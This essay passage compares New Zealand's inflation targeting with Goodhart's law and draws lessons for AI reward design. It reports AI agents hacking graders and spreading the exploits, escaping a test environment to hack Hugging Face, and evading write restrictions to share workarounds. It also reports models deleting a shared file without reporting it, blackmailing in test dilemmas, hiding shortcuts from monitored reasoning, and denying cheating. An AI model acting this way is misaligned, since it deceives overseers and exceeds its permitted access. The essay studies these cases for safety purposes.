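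Kuttner and Posen (1999), in *Does Talk Matter After All?*, compared New Zealand with Canada and Britain, which also had targets but no comparable legal penalty, to test whether formal punishment made a difference. One sign of successful targeting is that high inflation in one period no longer predicts high inflation in the next. After targeting began, the correlation between one month's inflation and the next fell from 0.45 to about zero in Britain, and a similar quarterly measure fell from 0.64 to about zero in New Zealand. Canada's inflation had shown little persistence even before its target.

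They concluded that New Zealand's stricter arrangement had not produced noticeably better results. The evidence is thin because New Zealand had only quarterly data and the fall there was not statistically significant. The test also concerns control of inflation, not honesty. Still, if central bankers do about as well without the threat of dismissal, that threat probably wasn't their main reason for trying.

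### Officials who wanted low inflation anyway

A simpler explanation is that central bankers had little reason to game the target, for example by distorting the inflation figures, because they wanted the low and stable inflation it was meant to achieve.

New Zealand chose its officials partly for their aversion to inflation. *Transparent Monetary Policy*, a history of the country's inflation targeting, describes the framework as hiring an "inflation-averse central banker" and giving that person independence. Brash recalls that the Treasury and the Bank largely agreed that getting inflation under control was important. In a theoretical model, Walsh found that a central banker who could choose how to be judged would choose to be judged on inflation alone, however much society cared about unemployment.

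Australia's experience supports this explanation. Its central bank still operates under a law much like the one passed in 1959 and has objectives besides inflation. It adopted a target only in mid-1993, after inflation had come down, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Six Years of Inflation Targeting*. Yet Brash reports that inflation in Australia and New Zealand was very similar during the 1990s. He also cites a study by Guy Debelle which found that the two countries lost similar amounts of output by reducing inflation, although Brash doubts that the comparison is fair because New Zealand's inflation had been worse.

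New Zealand's unusual contract was therefore not necessary for low inflation. But the Australian case isn't evidence that good intentions were sufficient, because inflation was falling in most rich countries and Australia did eventually adopt a target. Good intentions are also not guaranteed to last, because a governor appointed for a commitment to low inflation may be followed by one who cares more about staying in office. Rules about measurement and publication matter more under the second governor.

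### Whether the number was under enough pressure

An official has a reason to cheat when the gain from a better figure outweighs the risk and discomfort of cheating. Separate measurement, long horizons and published reasons make cheating riskier or less effective, while fixed pay, written exceptions and a forgiving minister reduce the gain. Either set of features could produce an honest figure, and New Zealand had some of both, so its record doesn't show which mattered more.

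Anyone who uses inflation targeting as a counterexample to Goodhart's law needs to show what central bankers stood to lose by missing the target. Their pay did not depend on it, and the minister kept Brash on after a miss. If the pressure on them was weak, the fact that the inflation figure remained a good measure is little evidence about what would happen to a measure that decides people's income or career.

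New Zealand is still a counterexample to the universal gaming claim, which makes no exception for targets with mild consequences. A defender could narrow the claim to say that every measure fails under strong enough pressure, and New Zealand's case can't refute that. But the narrower claim needs a way to judge the pressure in advance, such as how much of a person's pay depends on the number or how likely they are to be fired. Otherwise, whenever a target survives, defenders can say that the pressure must have been too weak.

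By that standard, the evidence covers moderate pressure reasonably well but hardly covers very strong pressure. Brash's job was formally at risk in 1995, although he was unlikely to lose it. Governments faced angry voters in 2022 and mostly let the official figures show how bad inflation was. Brazil's government, which faced an election and could set fuel prices, did hold down the official inflation figure.

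Goodhart's options would have provided a much harder test, because in 1995 the Bank's senior staff could have collected their money just by excluding fruit and vegetables from the inflation measure.

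## What the case implies for the design of AI rewards

AI companies put much more pressure on their measures than New Zealand put on its inflation figure. In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts a task many times, and a grader (a person, a program or another model) gives each attempt a score called the reward. Training then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Reward hacking happens when a model scores highly in ways its designers did not want. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* mentions hardcoding test cases, which means writing a program that recognises the test questions and returns stored answers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a model that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting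 it.

The history of inflation targets suggests two ways to reduce reward hacking. Developers can reward something close to the goal, and they can copy the safeguards around an inflation target. Both ideas are inferences from central banking, though AI researchers have tested some of the same measures for other reasons.

### Proofs and software tests

A reward for proving theorems in a formal language is about as close to the goal as a reward can get. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. Suppose a developer gives a model one point for each theorem whose proof the checker accepts. The model can earn the point by proving the theorem, which is what the developer wants, or by exploiting a bug in the checker or a mistake in how someone translated the theorem into the formal language. These gaps between the reward and the goal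 are small, and a mathematician can check the translation without reading the proof.

Software tests are a looser proxy. Suppose a developer wants a program that recognises leap years, and tests it on 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. A correct program passes, but so does one that returns yes for 2000 and 2024 and no for every other year, which gives the wrong answer for 2028. A model doesn't need this kind of shortcut for such an easy problem, but on a hard one it may be the only way to pass that the model can find.

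Anthropic has measured how often its models cheat on coding problems that are impossible to solve as set. According to *Reward Hacking*, a digest of one of the company's safety documents, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, and on 20.0% when its instructions discouraged cheating. The figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, were 45.0% and 37.5%. The instructions reduced cheating, but both models still cheated often.

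Even in mathematics, a precise goal is not enough if the grading software has a flaw, because the model's reward comes from the grader. Google DeepMind set 100 AI agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the method spread through the group in 27 minutes, according to *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026). Although their instructions forbade cheating, 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating.

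### Training on cases like the test

Many goals have no equivalent of a proof checker. Nobody can verify that a model will behave ethically in every situation, so developers test it in a sample of situations and hope the results carry over to the others.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when developers train a model on situations like those used to test it. The test consisted of fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its assigned goal, or avoid being shut down, by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer. The team generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, on responses that avoided the wrongdoing.

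| Training data | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples, with better ethical reasoning in the responses | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same | about 1% |
| A much smaller set of advice to people facing dilemmas | about 1% |

The training on similar dilemmas eventually greatly improved results on this test, but it did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits of other kinds of situation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had some of this training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

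It is as if a government found out which shops the statisticians visit and subsidised only those. The index would fall, but most people would pay the same prices as before. In Anthropic's case nobody was trying to deceive anyone, but after the training, a low rate of misbehaviour on the test was much weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The problem is closer to Goodhart's 1975 remark about statistical regularities than to cheating.

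The advice data worked better. In these conversations a person describes a difficult situation and the model suggests what to do, so the model is never in that situation itself. The model trained on them did as well on the test with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and it did best of the models compared on the separate audit. Kutasov and colleagues think the quality of the reasoning mattered most. When they did not have Claude rewrite each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

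Most of these experiments trained the model to imitate good examples, not with rewards, though the researchers report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same dilemmas. If that is right, a reward can closely match the test and still differ greatly from the goal.

### Why strong selection can backfire

Even a good proxy contains some error, and the kind of error matters a great deal when a developer selects hard for high scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from a simple equation:

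score = true value + error

They first assume that the error is unrelated to the true value, and ask what happens to the true value as someone keeps only the highest scores. The answer depends on the tails of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. Very large errors almost never happen when the tails are thin, as in the normal distribution, but they occasionally occur when the tails are heavy, as billionaires do in a list of incomes.

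Suppose half of a model's answers are good (true value 1) and half are bad (true value 0). The grader's errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.5. The table compares normal errors with heavy-tailed errors (a t distribution with three degrees of freedom) that have the same average and standard deviation.

| Lowest score kept | Good answers among those kept, thin tails | Good answers among those kept, heavy tails | Share of answers kept, heavy tails |
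|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 96% | 1 in 4 |
| 2 | 99.9% | 87% | 1 in 86 |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 76% | 1 in 500 |
| 5 | practically no scores this high | 66% | 1 in 3,200 |
| 10 | practically no scores this high | 58% | 1 in 32,000 |

Mild selection for high scores works well whether the errors in the score have heavy or thin tails. With heavy tails, strong selection loses most of the benefit. If a good answer is worth 1 and a bad answer 0, the good answer needs an error of 9 to score 10 and the bad answer needs an error of 10. These errors are almost equally likely, so a score of 10 is hardly any evidence of quality. With thin tails, an error of 3 is tens of thousands of times rarer than an error of 2, so almost every answer that scores 3 is good.

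El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it a weak Goodhart's law when further selection is useless for the goal, and a strong one when it does harm. They also suggest a rough limit for cases where the true value has a maximum and the errors are small but heavy-tailed. If the correlation between score and true value is ρ, it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller share of candidates than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

This means keeping about half the candidates if the correlation is 0.9, and 14% if it is 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

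These limits depend on the true value having a maximum, which matters because few real-world measures come near a correlation of 0.99995. If a few candidates are worth vastly more than the rest, a high score more often reflects a high true value. In one of their examples of this kind, selection became harmful only when it was strict enough to pick about one candidate in four million. If the true values have heavier tails than the errors, the score remains an excellent guide however strict the selection is.

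They also simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes gradually shift towards whatever the program shows. The designers' measure underestimated this shift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the true goal, while the best version scored 56,539. They don't present this as strong evidence about real systems, but it does show that even when a measure correlates strongly with the true goal across all candidates, the candidate that scores highest on it can do badly on the true goal.

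Cheating usually breaks the assumption that errors are unrelated to true value. The leap-year program with stored answers has a large error because it is a bad program. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) therefore allowed the two to be related. In the case they call benign, both follow normal distributions and the true value varies more than the error. Selecting for high scores then keeps raising the true value, even though the correlation between score and true value among the top candidates falls to zero. In another example, the errors have heavy tails and the largest errors tend to go with the lowest true values. The average true value of the selected candidates then falls towards zero as the minimum score for selection rises. For one choice of tail, doubling that minimum cuts the average to about a quarter.

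By comparison, errors in official inflation seem to have been fairly small, even in Brazil. Larger errors presumably become possible when a government interferes with its statistics agency, as Argentina's did.

Nobody knows how common heavy-tailed errors are in AI rewards, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for research on this. Where a model can change its own score, the error may have no upper limit. This is a good reason to worry more about flaws in the grader that a model can exploit than about the grader's everyday inaccuracy.

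### Rewards with a ceiling

Unlike an inflation target, many AI rewards have no upper limit, so a higher score is always better. A developer could copy the inflation target by giving no extra reward above a certain score.

In the heavy-tailed example, suppose the reward stops rising at a score of 2. All answers above 2 then get the same reward, and 87% of them are good. Without a ceiling, training would favour the answers with the highest scores, and only 58% of those above 10 are good. But with a ceiling, an excellent answer may get no more reward than an adequate one, and the designer has to choose the ceiling without knowing how the errors are distributed.

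But a ceiling does not help when cheating is the easiest way to reach it. The program with stored answers passes all four leap-year tests, which is already the highest possible score, so a ceiling would not rule it out. Brazil's government had a similar opportunity to cheat when it kept inflation just under 6.5%.

The lower end of an inflation target suggests that developers could also use ranges to treat some high scores as a warning. Anthropic's impossible coding problems already work this way. An honest model should fail them, so developers can mix a few into a test and look closely at any model that passes them.

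Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers a different way to make cheating less attractive. If a model has an unintended motive that is easy to satisfy, such as a desire for high reward, developers could satisfy it as long as they do not catch the model doing anything dangerous. The model would then have less to gain by working against them. This resembles the fixed salary of New Zealand's central bank governor.

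A fixed reward can't replace the ordinary one during training, however. In common training methods, the push towards repeating an attempt is roughly proportional to

reward for the attempt − average reward

If every attempt gets the same reward, the model has no difference in reward to learn from. A central bank governor can work for a fixed salary because they already have skills and motives that the salary doesn't have to create.

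### Measurement out of the model's reach

An agency separate from the central bank compiles the CPI. The AI equivalent is to run the grader on a separate system, hide the tests and give the model no way to alter its score. This is probably the easiest safeguard to copy, and it blocks the crudest kinds of cheating.

Capable models have sometimes got past such barriers. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). In June 2026, according to Clark's *Import AI 472* (2026), agents that were allowed to read the internet but not write on it found a way to post on an obscure German wiki, where they left 18,000 posts pooling results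 and sharing ways around their restrictions.

A developer can also learn about cheating by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This reasoning is only useful for that purpose while the model has no incentive to change what it writes. Google removed some of its usefulness by accident in one training run, where a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discusses Google's approach to the safety of the model.

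*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more findings from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of it in the solutions became 26% more frequent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number left out of the reasoning roughly quadrupled.

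The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, but the evidence about the cause is fairly good. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Like Muldoon's price freeze, the penalty suppressed the sign of a problem without removing the cause. Developers would do better to keep some measures out of the reward and use them only to check on the model.

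### Limits on training

A central bank does not have to meet its inflation target when doing so would cause too much harm, and a developer can likewise stop training before the reward reaches its maximum.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how training an agent on a proxy affects the true reward. They used small simulated worlds, such as a grid of squares that an agent has to cross. For each world, they defined a true reward and a series of proxies that resembled it to varying degrees, then trained agents on the proxies with increasing intensity. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as training intensified. They call this effect "common (albeit not universal)".

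That figure is further evidence against the claim that gaming is universal, and it comes from agents with no scruples. But it depends on how the researchers chose the proxies, so we should not expect the same percentage in other settings.

In their geometric explanation, every possible way of behaving is a point inside a solid with flat walls, and each reward is a direction. Training moves the agent in the proxy reward's direction until it meets a wall. The agent then slides along the wall, and at each edge it may have to turn further from its original direction. The early steps usually improve the true reward too, but later steps may reduce it.

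This leads to a rule for when to stop. If a walker's compass is known to be off by at most 30 degrees, a step 50 degrees from the needle is at most 80 degrees from the true direction, so it can't take the walker backwards. A step 70 degrees from the needle could be 100 degrees from the true direction, which would take the walker backwards. The walker should therefore stop when the walls leave only steps more than 60 degrees from the needle. Karwowski and colleagues proved that a stopping method based on this idea avoids the fall in true reward.

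The guarantee requires stopping training early, which is too soon if the proxy was accurate all along. It also requires someone to know in advance how wrong the proxy might be and to calculate the direction in which training is moving. This is feasible for an agent in a small grid but much harder for a language model, because nobody can list all its possible behaviours.

Language-model developers often use a simpler safeguard, which is to subtract points from the reward as the model's behaviour moves further from what it was before this stage of training. Majka and El-Mhamdi summarise a later proof that this penalty can fail when rewards have heavy tails. In that case there is always some behaviour with a very high score, a small penalty and a low true value. The proof does not show that ordinary training will find this behaviour.

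Better graders may reduce the need for a brake on optimization. Karwowski and colleagues cite experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023), who trained language models against an imitation of a more trusted grader. The trusted grader's scores for the models rose and then fell, but they fell more gently when the imitation was a larger model or had learned from more data.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring what makes some traits more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as working out what the grader rewards. This is awkward for developers, because Kutasov and colleagues found that more varied data improved behaviour. Both could be right, since variety makes narrow tricks less useful and general ones more useful.

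### Goodhart's own work on machine learning

Goodhart returned to his law in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). The paper considers a statistician who builds a prediction formula from honest data and publishes it. People then alter their own data to get a more favorable prediction, at some cost to themselves. A lender's credit-scoring formula is a typical case.

Suppose the formula adds 2 points for each unit of savings in an applicant's account. Applicants can inflate the balance by borrowing from relatives for a day. Inflating it by *a* units adds 2*a* points to their score, but the trouble of doing so is as bad for them as losing 2*a*² points. Their best choice is to inflate it by half a unit, which raises their score by 1 point for trouble equivalent to losing half a point. Every score is then 1 point too high, an error that the paper calls Goodhart bias.

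If the lender knows what manipulation costs, it can correct for it in this example by subtracting 1 point from everyone. The predictions are then as accurate as before. But applicants still have to inflate their balances, even though this no longer fools the lender, because anyone who stopped would lose a point and save only half a point.

The general method has three steps:

1. Choose a candidate formula.
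2. Work out how people would manipulate their data in response to it.
3. Pick the formula that predicts best after this manipulation.

A cruder remedy is to give each input less weight. Halving the weight on savings from 2 to 1 cuts the bias from 1 point to a quarter of a point, because people gain less from each unit and inflate their balances less. Averaging several different formulas also reduces how much people spend on manipulation.

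The paper studies people who game a model. In reward hacking the model games its developers, but the paper's method still suggests a useful routine for reward design. Before the main training run, a developer could have a capable model look for ways to cheat the proposed reward, then correct the reward for the ones it finds. Combining several graders may help for the same reason that averaging formulas does, and Majka and El-Mhamdi also recommend research on combining proxies.

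The correction depends on how hard manipulation is, and manipulation probably gets easier as models improve. If inflating the balance became four times easier, applicants would inflate it by two units and the bias would rise from 1 point to 4. A lender who kept subtracting 1 point would leave 3 points of bias uncorrected. Similarly, a reward that developers have corrected for one model's manipulation may not be safe for the next model.

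### How a trained model differs from a central bank

A central bank has few chances to discover an easy way to fake success. If it sets interest rates eight times a year, it makes 288 decisions in 36 years. If each decision had a 1 in 100,000 chance of revealing such a trick, the bank would almost certainly not find it in that time. With the same odds per attempt, a training run with a million attempts would find it about ten times.

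Training also makes a successful trick more common. If the odds that a model uses it start at 1 in 100,000 and double with each round of training, the model will use it about 1% of the time after 10 rounds and more than half the time after 17. Nobody has to intend this, and the early increases are easy to miss. Officials learn from success too, but no process turns each rewarded lapse into a habit of the whole institution within days.

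A language model also searches a much wider range of options than a central bank. It can write any text or program, while a central bank mainly moves one interest rate, usually in small steps, and other banks have already tried most of the settings it might choose. This makes heavy-tailed errors more worrying for AI rewards, because a few very strange answers may score far better than anything the designers imagined.

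Central bankers also mostly lacked the means to change the official inflation figure, which in New Zealand is produced by a separate agency, Statistics New Zealand. A coding model, however, may have access to the computer that runs the tests used to score it. Developers can restrict this access, but the Hugging Face incident suggests that the restrictions need to improve as the models do.

The most important difference may be in motives. New Zealand appointed governors who already disliked inflation, so the target did not have to create that attitude. In reinforcement learning, the reward helps form the model's motives. A model that behaves well might have learned to pursue the goal itself or to do whatever the grader rewards, and its behavior looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

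Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. According to one set of documents, graders reward a certain programming style, while users or OpenAI's leaders prefer the opposite style. The other set reversed the preferences. The researchers then calculated

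grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy uses it

If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that cared only about users would have a negative gap. The gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. The gaps stayed small when the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders, or set either group against an invented European law.

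The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. What the model had learned about the grader affected whether it kept the promise far more in the late version than in the early one.

The late versions came from a single run without safety training, so released models may behave differently. Training on invented documents could also have side effects. But the method seems to detect roughly what it should, since the gap was 86 points for a model that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to hack rewards, compared with 33 before that training.

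Seeking reward is different from reward hacking. A model can hack its reward by skipping difficult tests out of habit, without representing a grader at all, and a model that seeks reward can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. The second model is like an official who keeps inflation low only because the minister checks the figure. New Zealand's framework was probably never tested with a governor like that.

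Developers can do something like appointing a governor with the right attitude. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about AIs that act well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. This reduced the blackmail rate in their test from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, similar improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. A rate of 19% is still far too high, but the result suggests that developers should work on a model's motives separately and not rely on the reward to produce them.

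### Public scrutiny of models and their developers

A model has no stake in its reputation comparable to that of a central bank governor who has to justify decisions in public. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

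The companies that train the models do have reputations. Since December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan has published its own measurements of how often models hack rewards, based on 25 scenarios with repeated attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked rewards in 0.8% of tests, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The rate was 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

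Differences this large suggest that developers have a good deal of control over reward hacking. But a low rate could mean either that a model rarely cheats or that its developer trained it on similar scenarios, and only the first would carry over to real work. Gray Swan could learn more by changing its scenarios regularly and keeping the new ones secret.

Inflation targeting is a better guide to holding AI companies accountable than to training models, because an inflation target applies to people who make a limited number of decisions and have to defend them in public. According to InternetUA, most public data on model safety still comes from the developers' own tests, just as New Zealand's central bank once calculated its own measure of underlying inflation. Publishing independent test results alongside the companies' figures for the same models could help keep the companies honest, as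 New Zealand's newspapers did with headline and underlying inflation.
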